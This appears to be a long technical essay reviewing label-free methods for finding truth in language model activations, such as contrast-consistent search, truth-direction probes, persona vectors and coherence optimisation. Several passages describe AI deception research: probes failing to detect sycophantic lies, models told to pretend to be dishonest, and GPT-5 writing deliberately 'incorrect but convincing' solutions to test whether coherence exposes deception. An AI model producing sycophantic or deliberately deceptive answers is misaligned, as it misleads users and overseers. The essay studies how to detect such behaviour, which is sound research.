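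Truth has high variance only if the dataset contains a good mix of correct answers. Suppose "positive" is correct for 90% of the reviews, and a text scores +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is not. The "positive" texts then average +0.8, and subtracting this average leaves most of them at +0.2. The variance of the pair differences along the truth direction falls from 4 in a balanced dataset to 1.44, so the probe could now find a weaker competing feature instead. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues balanced all their training sets between the two answers. A developer would need some information about the correct labels to do the same, so the method is less independent of labels than it appears.

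### How can one model represent several people's beliefs?

The Alice experiments matter most if models routinely represent what other people believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a reason to expect this. The internet is full of contradictions, but a single document usually has an author whose beliefs fit together. Suppose a text claims that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else such an author would believe, even though the claim is false and rare. On this account, the model doesn't start with a fixed set of beliefs. It uses the text to narrow down who the author could be, and therefore which beliefs should shape the next sentence.

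Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for two sets of beliefs in the same activations. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version. In the other she misses it, so she believes the false statement "the milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers used labeled examples to train linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. One kind of probe predicted whether a statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether the main character believed it.

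Probes on many attention heads identified what was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at identifying what the character believed, but accuracy exceeded 80% for a group of heads in the middle layers. On some heads, a single probe distinguished all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while random shifts left it at 33%. Its accuracy on characters with correct beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. A second model, DeepSeek-7B, improved from 47% to 74% on mistaken characters but hardly improved at answering both versions of a story correctly.

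This is direct evidence that one set of activations can contain both the facts and a character's mistaken view of them. It doesn't show that a label-free method would find either, because the probes needed labels. Noor is also a character in a short story, and her mistake depends on what she saw there, unlike a misconception shared by millions of people. Zhu and colleagues describe the true-in-the-story probe as reading the model's own belief, but it could equally be reading the narrator's.

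Recent work has found directions for whole characters as well as for single beliefs. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) calculates one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. For each suitable prompt $i$ in a set $S$, it compares the average activations of an altruistic response, $P_i$, with those of a non-altruistic one, $N_i$:

$$x=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(P_i-N_i)$$

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) repeats this kind of calculation for 240 character traits and uses PCA to find the main ways the resulting directions differ. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes related work in which a model played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. A few dimensions captured most of the variation between the roles, and the main one measured how close a role was to the usual helpful assistant. Pushing pretrained models along this dimension brought out helpful human characters, which suggests that the structure exists before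 assistant training.

A few dimensions can describe many belief systems, because positions along them can combine in many ways. These directions describe who is speaking rather than what the speaker thinks of each statement. If the same character speaks in every prompt, normalisation removes the character's direction, but the character could still affect a probe by changing which judgments about the statements are most prominent.

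### Removing the competing feature

Laurito and colleagues propose a repair called cluster normalisation, which tries to remove distractions before the probe trains:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Group similar averages with a clustering algorithm, which decides for itself how many groups to make.
3. Normalise each group separately, treating its "positive" and "negative" texts separately as before.
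4. Train CCS or PCA on all the pairs together.

In the "Banana" group, all texts with the answer "positive" have the value +1 on the combined direction in the earlier table, so their average is +1 and subtracting it leaves 0. Subtracting the average also leaves 0 for the other three kinds of text, which removes the distraction. The truth feature remains as long as each group contains a reasonable mix of good and bad reviews.

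On Mistral-7B, the repair recovered much of the lost accuracy. The table gives averages over 50 probes on the film reviews.

| Competing feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

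Alice's stated opinion did less damage than Farquhar and colleagues had found. With the usual normalisation, most of Mistral's CCS probes were near chance on the reviews, but only a few tracked her opinion. Across six models the repair usually helped, but it made the CCS probes worse on Phi-2. The repair can work only when the distracting feature produces recognisable clusters, which a subtler one may not do. When Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic features in 2026, no technique worked reliably well.

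Cluster normalisation made almost no difference to the results with differently worded prompts, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. The method groups questions using the average of the two halves of each pair. One half is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out of the average. The algorithm then cannot group questions by their correct answers, so normalisation preserves the feature the probe is looking for. But most people would also accept one half and reject the other, so human belief cancels out in the same way and normalisation preserves it too. Alice's stated verdict does not cancel, because the same words appear in both halves, so normalisation can remove it.

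## How prominent is truth inside pretrained models?

When several features pass the same consistency checks, a label-free method tends to return the most prominent one. "Prominent" can mean at least four things, and a feature can be prominent in one sense but not the others.

| Kind of prominence | How researchers measure it | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | How much the activations differ along the truth direction, compared with other directions | PCA and, to a large extent, CCS |
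| Examples needed | Accuracy after fitting a probe to one, two, four or more contrast pairs | CCS on small datasets |
| Spread across topics | Accuracy on one topic after training on another | Any method used on mixed questions |
| Ease of evoking by prompt | Accuracy of the model's outputs after a short prompt, or after examples with random labels | ICM and simpler prompting methods |

High accuracy from a probe trained on labels doesn't show that truth is prominent in a model. Such a probe can find a direction that separates true from false statements but accounts for only a thousandth of the variance. PCA would almost certainly miss that direction.

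### The early evidence

In 2022, Burns and colleagues argued that truth is a salient feature, using the first three measurements. To see how many examples CCS needs, they trained it on one contrast pair, then two, four and so on, with 32 random draws at each size. It often did well with very few pairs and sometimes with only one, though the results varied a lot between datasets. One pair can be enough only if its two halves differ in roughly the same way as the halves of the other pairs. The test was also easier than a real application, because it used the prompt that gave each model the highest accuracy on each dataset, and choosing that prompt requires labels.

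Their evidence about variance was that PCA on the differences between paired texts, and a search for a direction along which those differences form two clumps, both do nearly as well as CCS on average. The results varied by model. PCA scored 65.7% to CCS's 62.1% on RoBERTa, but 65.3% to CCS's 77.6% on T0. These results concern only the differences, so truth could still account for very little of the variance in the original activations.

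The truth direction also transferred between tasks. CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

Later work mostly used labeled statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi describe the two best-known studies in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could separate true from false factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and that the direction it learned also worked on other topics and sentence structures. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones because models represent truth in two dimensions rather than one.

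Some algebra explains the proposal. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for one containing "not". A statement's position is $\tau$ along the first direction, $t_G$, and $\tau p$ along the second, $t_P$. A probe that gives these directions weights $a$ and $b$ produces the score

$$a\tau+b\,\tau p=(a+bp)\,\tau$$

If all the training sentences are ordinary, $p$ is always 1 and the two positions are identical, so the training labels don't determine how the probe divides its weight between them. On negated sentences the score becomes $(a-b)\tau$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the probe gets every negated sentence wrong, which would explain the below-chance accuracies that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

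The consistency loss in CCS would reject $t_P$, because it penalizes features that give a statement and its negation the same value. Along $t_P$, that value is the product of truth $\tau$ and polarity $p$, which is $1\times1$ for "Paris is in France" and $(-1)\times(-1)$ for "Paris is not in France". The negation rule can thus exclude a feature that labels on ordinary sentences would allow, but it doesn't exclude human belief, which also reverses under negation.

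### Do truth directions carry over to new questions?

Whether a truth direction still separates true from false statements when they are negated seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

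The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six only in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures come from weak models rather than weak probes. However, they used a low threshold, counting anything above 0.5 as a success.

The same models differ in how far apart the average true and average false statements are, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B this ratio peaks at layer 12 of 32. In Llama-2-7B it peaks only for Spanish–English translations, with little separation on other topics. This structure clearly comes from training. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes on the animal statements scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

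Changing the question format hurt the probes less. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting five worked examples before the question had almost the same effect whether all five were right or the last three were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues' Alice examples had a much larger effect on CCS. This may be because Bao and colleagues used labels to fix their probes' directions before testing them with misleading examples, whereas the CCS direction was fitted to activations that the Alice examples had already altered.

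Poulis and colleagues found sharper limits in four assistant models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was nearly perfect by layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated versions because it classified true statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing. A label-free method could find different features in the same model depending on the layer it is applied to.

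Probes also did poorly when the test statements were harder than the training statements. Those trained on single facts about cities failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was there, but training on the shorter lists found the wrong direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. These results are discouraging for training on easy items and applying the probe to hard ones, although the harder statements were also longer, so length may be part of the cause.

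Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probes. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. This sounds worse than it may be, because most directions in a model's activations have very little variance and so hardly affect a probe's output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a measure that takes this into account:

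$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure that uses $\Sigma$ explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary angle between probes explained 56%. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still classify most statements the same way.

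Ying and colleagues used it to study five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes all did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The second failure is partly due to how the study defined lies, because it counted true statements as the lies in this case, and a probe for literal truth should get those wrong.

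A probe trained on every dataset at once did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists even though training on one domain may not find it. Ying and colleagues then removed this direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across all domains. After removing these, they found further directions that each worked on a single domain. They conclude that models contain truth directions with every degree of generality. A label-free method could therefore avoid every competing feature and still return a version of truth that works only in some domains. Finding the general version took labels from every domain.

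Probes did somewhat better on this test in pretrained models than in assistants. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Studies of assistant models may therefore understate how widely truth directions generalize in the models that ICM uses.

### Why would predicting text produce a truth feature?

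Pretraining data doesn't label sentences as true or false, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

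They tested the idea on artificial text in which each example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the average error in predicting the second attribute by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

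This is 1 bit when half the examples are correct but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In a very small model, the truth feature arises as follows:

1. The model reads a subject, such as the capital of France, and recalls the attribute that usually goes with it.
2. It combines the recalled attribute with the one in the text. If they match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter list of numbers in the sense of geometric length. If they differ, more remains.
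3. A normalisation layer, a standard part of these models, rescales the result to a fixed length. This enlarges whatever else is in the shorter vector, including the prediction for the second subject.
4. The model therefore predicts the usual attribute confidently after a true statement and hesitantly after a false one. After the rescaling, a linear probe can separate the two cases.

When 99% of the training examples were correct, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear truth feature appeared only after about 7,500. The feature never appeared in these trained models when every example was correct, because it would not have improved their predictions.

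The pretrained model Llama-3-8B behaved as the theory predicts. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Even after false sentences, shifting the activations from the average false statement towards the average true one made the correct answer more probable again. The evidence from natural text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues report that in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody died and nothing burned down contains two "false" events.

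The theory also gives no reason to expect a separate feature for truth where mainstream belief is wrong. In the artificial text, the "true" attribute is the most frequent one. If most writers say that red angers bulls, the model will recall that claim and treat the correct one as the mismatch. Clustering wouldn't fix this, because the people who are wrong about bulls are mostly ordinary writers who are right about nearly everything else, so their mistake appears among true statements. The mechanism should still separate mainstream claims from fringe ones like the moon hoax.

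*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) supports the same conclusion with experiments on contradictory training data. It reports that models did not filter out a single coherent false rule in any of the coherent conditions tested, whatever their size or architecture. On this account, models retain false material that is consistent or learnable.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a related explanation. No single source is right about everything, but reliable sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept. A model could group them into a truthful persona and use it to predict what such a source would say on a new subject.

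To test this, they trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before training and 74% after. Human raters rated 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on untruthful answers reduced the automatic rating to 10%, while training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Since the training facts were unrelated to the test questions, something more general must have changed. The change may have been fairly shallow, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the human rating only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

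Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial world in which each arithmetic symbol has two meanings, one of which is randomly chosen as "true". Some simulated writers mostly use the true meanings and others mostly use the false ones. Probes predicted whether a model's answer would be truthful more reliably when the same writers were truthful about every symbol than when each was truthful about a different set of symbols. The models also represented both answers at once. For the four writers tested, a probe recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, far above its accuracy for unrelated answers.

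In the probing experiment, the two groups of writers were the same size and equally consistent. Swapping the names "true" and "false" would leave the training data looking the same, so a label-free method could find the division between the groups but not identify which group was right. Real text is less symmetrical, since reliable sources may outnumber unreliable ones or agree with each other more. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the persona tracks truth or only superficial features of truthful writing.

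### How easily does a prompt bring out the right answers?

A prompt can bring out correct answers even if truth accounts for little of the variance, so how readily prompts bring out truth has to be tested separately. Shrivastava and colleagues ran such tests while studying which parts of ICM matter. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 models on four datasets from Wen and colleagues' paper: Alpaca, TruthfulQA, GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and a set called Gender.

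Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. The labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what the task looks like. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of several correctly labeled ones. Compared with no examples, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA, but lowered it on Gender.

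On GSM8K, the model reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping, which puts the model's own answers into the next prompt as labels, closed most such gaps in two rounds, with eight examples in the first prompt and 128 in the second. On Gender, one round matched correct labels. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's first answers, after removing contradictions, did nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

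On these datasets, ICM's search seems to achieve little that a few rounds of prompting cannot. Most of the accuracy comes from the model recognising the task and giving its default answers, so high accuracy here is poor evidence that the search itself helps. Coherence may still matter, because bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly. ICM also took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 items, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

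Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's published results, which weakens the comparison. With Wen and colleagues' code and settings, accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 items. They therefore compared their methods with the published figures, which came from prompts ending in a stray space that may have lowered the scores. Fine-tuning on much larger sets of correct labels added about 10 points on Alpaca and GSM8K, but with the simple methods, larger sets of self-generated labels added much less, usually nothing, and sometimes reduced accuracy to near chance.

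They also warn that TruthfulQA may leak its answers. The dataset gives several replies to each question, and the consistency rule requires two replies to have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. Only the correct labeling and its reverse satisfy this rule for each question. If the model recognises one reply as plainly false, the rule determines the labels of all the others, including ones the model could not have judged alone.

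Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that, in all four datasets, the training set contains roughly equal numbers of true and false items, every item has an objective answer, and no common feature is more salient than truth. They see no strong reason to expect the same methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of a very capable model, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

### Can these datasets tell truth from common belief?

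Only items on which truth and popular belief differ can show which of the two a probe follows. Poulis and colleagues tested their probes on 478 statements about cities. If most people were wrong about 2% of them, a probe that followed popular belief perfectly would score 98%, and only about ten statements would distinguish it from a probe that followed truth. GSM8K has a similar problem, because a careful person who works through a sum gets the right answer. Alpaca can't be used to separate truth from belief at all, because its standard of correctness is a judgement about which reply is better.

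The five kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' study make it harder to tell truth from predicted human belief. Their true statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and their ethical truths are behaviours that people generally recognise as ethical. A direction that works for both these and facts such as the boiling point of water could represent what an informed reader would accept in context. It could also represent truth, if the model treats the Frodo sentence as a claim about what happens in the story. The accuracy figures are consistent with both interpretations.

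MMLU is more useful, because a typical person does not know the answers to many of its expert questions. If Bao and colleagues' probes worked on MMLU, they were not simply tracking what the average person believes. They could still have been tracking what an expert believes, and Bao and colleagues think such probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

TruthfulQA is the only one of these datasets built around popular mistakes. Even without the leak, a high score would rule out that a method had found the most popular answers, but not that it had found the answers a well-informed person would give, because the answer key contains only what well-informed people already know.

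## When does the true labeling score highest?

A label-free method finds the truth only if the true labeling scores higher than its rivals and the search reaches it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, studies what the score rewards. Its theory explains how coherence can make a limited number of correct labels more useful, but doesn't show that coherence alone identifies the truth.

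### Coherence as a joint probability

Qiu and colleagues give coherence an exact meaning. Put the items in any order and take the model's probability for each label given the labels before it. The coherence of a labeling $L=(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)$ is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\chi(L)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(\ell_i\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_{i-1})=\log_2 P(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)$$

The second equality is the chain rule of probability, so coherence is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole labeling. It is never positive, and a labeling with a coherence of −20 has a probability of about one in a million.

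The same number measures description length. If a sender and receiver both have the model, the labeling can be compressed to about $-\chi(L)$ bits, because standard compression gives shorter codes to more probable messages. The results of 100 coin tosses take about 100 bits, but 100 true/false labels take fewer if they follow a pattern the model has learned.

The most coherent labeling can differ from the answers the model would choose one at a time. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to what a person puts on burgers and fries:

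| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to each question separately, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But mayo for both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a coherence of $\log_2 0.30=-1.74$, while every other possible pair has $\log_2 0.175=-2.51$.

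Coherence could correct a model's mistakes. If the correct answers support each other, the true labeling can score highest even where the model leans the wrong way on single questions. But a conspiracy theorist's answers can score highest in the same way if they support each other.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent labelings with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an item at random and redraws its label given all the others. A setting $\beta$ controls how strongly each redraw favours the most likely label. In the long run, each labeling $L$ appears with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(L)}$. At $\beta=1$ these are the model's own probabilities, and as $\beta$ grows the search concentrates on the most coherent labeling.

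Several existing methods closely resemble this search. In a debate, one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. If they take turns, each rewriting its argument in reply to the other's latest, the debate is Gibbs sampling with two items. This process makes the arguments fit each other without deciding which side is right. The published algorithm rewrites both arguments at once, so the equivalence holds for an argument and the reply to it, but not for two arguments written in the same round.

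Bootstrapping assigns labels to items one at a time, with the earlier labels in the prompt. It samples exactly from the joint distribution if it draws each label using the model's own probabilities, but only approximates Gibbs sampling if it favours likely labels more strongly. ICM's mutual predictability conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

### What do the theorems guarantee?

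Theorem 5.2 is about how far a labeling's accuracy on a sample can differ from its accuracy on the whole set. It assumes a fixed correct labeling and $N$ correct labels for items chosen independently and at random. Let $\alpha(L)$ be the accuracy of $L$ on all items and $\alpha_{\text{train}}(L)$ its accuracy on the $N$ labeled ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every labeling satisfies

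$$|\alpha(L)-\alpha_{\text{train}}(L)|\le\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(L)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a coherence of −20 bits and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, the numerator is $40+1.44+4.32=45.76$. The theorem then allows a gap of up to 0.48 with 100 labels and 0.15 with 1,000.

Coherence appears in the bound because it helps set each labeling's margin of error. The accuracy of one labeling on a random sample is usually close to its true accuracy, but someone who tries many labelings will eventually find one that fits the sample by luck. To allow for this, we divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the labelings in proportion to $2^{\chi(L)}$, the probability the model gives each. A labeling with a smaller share needs a wider margin. Calculating the gaps directly this way gives smaller values, 0.30 and 0.09.

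With no labels, $N$ is zero and the bound is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 22 labels or fewer, the bound in this example exceeds 1, so it allows any accuracy. Coherence reduces the number of labels needed to trust a labeling, but some labels are still needed to connect the labeling to the truth.

A follow-up result covers a method that picks the labeling with the highest value of sample accuracy minus this bound. If the true labeling has a coherence of −20, the chosen labeling is at least 70% accurate with 1,000 labels (again with $\delta=0.05$). With 100 labels, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 4%.

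Theorem 5.5 is about which model to use for measuring coherence. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over labelings and $\hat L$ the labeling this method picks. Write $\lambda$ for $\log_2(1/\delta)$, which grows as the permitted chance of failure shrinks. For any distribution $Q$ over labelings, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\alpha(\hat L)\ge \mathbb E_{L\sim Q}[\alpha(L)]-\sqrt{2\lambda/N}-\big(H[Q]+\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]\big)\sqrt{(2+o(1))/(\lambda N)}$$

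$H[Q]$ is the entropy of $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}[Q\|P]$ is the average number of extra bits it takes to describe labelings from $Q$ with a code designed for $P$. The term $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $\delta$ does. The published formula adds $H[Q]$, but the preceding step in the proof gives a minus sign. The sign doesn't affect the choice of $P$. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the correct labelings come from, or a sharpened or flattened version of it. The guarantee is highest when $P$ is as close as possible to $Q$. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice for $P$ because it is the best available approximation of $Q$.

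The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ is much larger than the description length of a typical labeling. If a typical labeling takes 20 bits to describe, $\delta$ must be far below one in a million. If $\lambda$ is 200, the first penalty alone is 0.63 with 1,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem maximises a lower bound that may be loose, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complicated labelings.

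Both theorems involve labels, yet the methods they are meant to explain use none. Conjecture 5.9 tries to close this gap by treating the pretraining text as the labels. If $B$ is the pretraining text, then

$$\log_2 P(L\mid B)+\log_2 P(B)=\log_2 P(L)+\log_2 P(B\mid L)$$

The pretraining text is fixed, so $P(B)$ is constant. Maximising the coherence of $L$ under the pretrained model therefore also maximises the right-hand side, which is higher when the labeling is simple and makes the pretraining text predictable.

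The conjecture is that this is asymptotically equivalent to maximising accuracy on the pretraining samples minus a complexity penalty, provided the number of unlabeled items $n$ satisfies

$$n\sim\frac14\cdot\frac{a^2}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot N$$

Here $N$ is the number of pretraining samples. A model that has learned only the new labels predicts those samples with an average of $a$ bits per sample and an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The average bits per new label, starting from no training, is $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives $n=12.5N$. The argument relies on two unproved approximations: that a model's total loss falls roughly linearly as its accuracy rises, and that the averages stabilize as the number of items grows.

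### Does pretraining text supply the right labels?

The guarantee requires a model close to the source of correct answers, but pretraining brings a model close to the source of human text. The two sources are similar where people are usually right. But suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer a probability of 0.95 because most writers repeat it. The correct label then lowers a labeling's score by 4.3 bits, while the wrong one lowers it by 0.07. The theorems remain valid, but a labeling that includes the error can score higher than the true one.

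The identity behind the conjecture has the same weakness. A labeling scores well if it helps predict the text, and labeling "red makes bulls angry" as true helps predict a lot of text. The text also includes experiments with bulls and corrections by experts, so the best explanation of all of it is arguably that red doesn't anger bulls although many people think it does. A sufficiently good model may well have learned this. But that explanation includes both a fact about bulls and a fact about people, and a set of labels could track either one.

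Qiu and colleagues consider the worry that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model's knowledge from its training data makes most coherent falsehoods score badly from the start. They also expect stronger reasoning models to notice contradictions that aren't obvious from the text. As a historical example, they argue that people came to reject the moral defence of slavery because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. They concede that it is an open question whether all this determines a unique answer.

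Like Ravfogel and colleagues' account of truth features, this reply works much better against hoaxes than against common misconceptions.

The paper also gives a condition for success, that the true labeling must be more coherent than the average labeling drawn at random from the model. This condition is too weak, because a search for the highest score returns the true labeling only if it scores higher than every other labeling.

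### How far do the experiments support the theory?

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. The most relevant one tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics problems, and, when told to, "incorrect but convincing" ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, then assigned probabilities to the solutions separately and together.

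Separately, the deceptive solutions got higher probabilities, so the weak model would have been a poor judge. But the honest solutions gained more from appearing together. Qiu and colleagues measured the gain for $k$ solutions $s_1,\dots,s_k$ as

$$\log_2 P(s_1,\dots,s_k)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2 P(s_i)$$

This gain separated honest from deceptive solutions, but coherence is the gain plus the sum of the separate log-probabilities, and that sum was higher for the deceptive solutions. So the experiment doesn't show that a search for coherence would have picked the honest ones. The deception was also artificial, as Qiu and colleagues note. There is little reason to expect errors made up for one problem to fit errors made up for another, whereas popular misconceptions can fit together quite well.

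In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of prior (the model that measures coherence), all from the Qwen3 family: pretrained models, chat models trained on human preferences, and models trained further on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They collected answers to open-ended research questions from eight other models and checked whether the models with better ratings on LMArena, a public ranking site, gave more coherent answers. As the prior grew larger, the agreement between coherence and ratings improved most for pretrained models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. They conclude that preference training makes coherence match accuracy less closely and that reasoning training partly reverses this.

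However, LMArena ratings come from people voting for the answer they prefer. The experiment therefore compares coherence with human approval, which is one of the things a label-free method might find instead of truth. The correlation is also weak evidence because it covers only eight models.

Another experiment used Gibbs sampling on GSM8K's arithmetic problems with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant model. Over 40 rounds, accuracy on 200 problems kept out of the search rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% with a different prompt and scoring method, so the search probably brought out an ability the model already had. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* treats it as a general limit that self-improvement cannot create information a model lacks.

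Some early searches also collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. To counter this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers with the original prompt instead of the current one.

### A simple model of truth against popular belief

The following calculation uses invented numbers. It builds on an example from Qiu and colleagues in which a hidden variable generates the labels. Here, that variable is the source of the labels, such as a truthful expert or a typical person. Qiu and colleagues think that a small number of personas account for much of the variation in opinions online.

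Each source $k$ has two properties:

- Its **prior weight** $w_k$ is the probability the model gives to that source before it has seen any labels.
- Its **predictability** $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to each label the source would choose, once the model knows which source it is dealing with.

Assume that the labels are independent given the source. If $L_k$ is the labeling that source $k$ would choose, its coherence is approximately

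$$\chi(L_k)\approx\log_2 w_k+n\log_2 p_k$$

The formula leaves out the small chance that another source produced the same labels. This omission is safe if the labelings differ on more than a few items.

Suppose the truthful source has a predictability of 0.8 and popular belief has 0.95. The model is less certain what the expert would say because some of the questions are hard, and more certain of the popular answers because it has read them many times. Suppose also that the truthful source starts out 1,000 times more probable than popular belief, perhaps because the prompt asks for careful and accurate answers. This gives the truthful source an initial advantage of $\log_2 1000\approx10$ bits.

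Each label gives popular belief an advantage of $\log_2(0.95/0.8)=0.248$ bits. Over 100 items that comes to 24.8 bits, so popular belief wins by about 15 bits despite the 1,000-to-1 odds against it. The crossover is at about 40 items. Truth has the higher coherence if

$$n\log_2\frac{p_{\text{belief}}}{p_{\text{truth}}}<\log_2\frac{w_{\text{truth}}}{w_{\text{belief}}}$$

The right-hand side is fixed, while the left-hand side grows with every item. On a large enough set, the more predictable source always wins.

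The example also shows why beating the average labeling isn't enough. Over 100 items, the true labeling takes 32 bits to encode, while a labeling drawn at random from the model takes about 72 on average. The true labeling therefore easily meets Qiu and colleagues' condition, but the popular labeling still scores higher because it takes only 17 bits.

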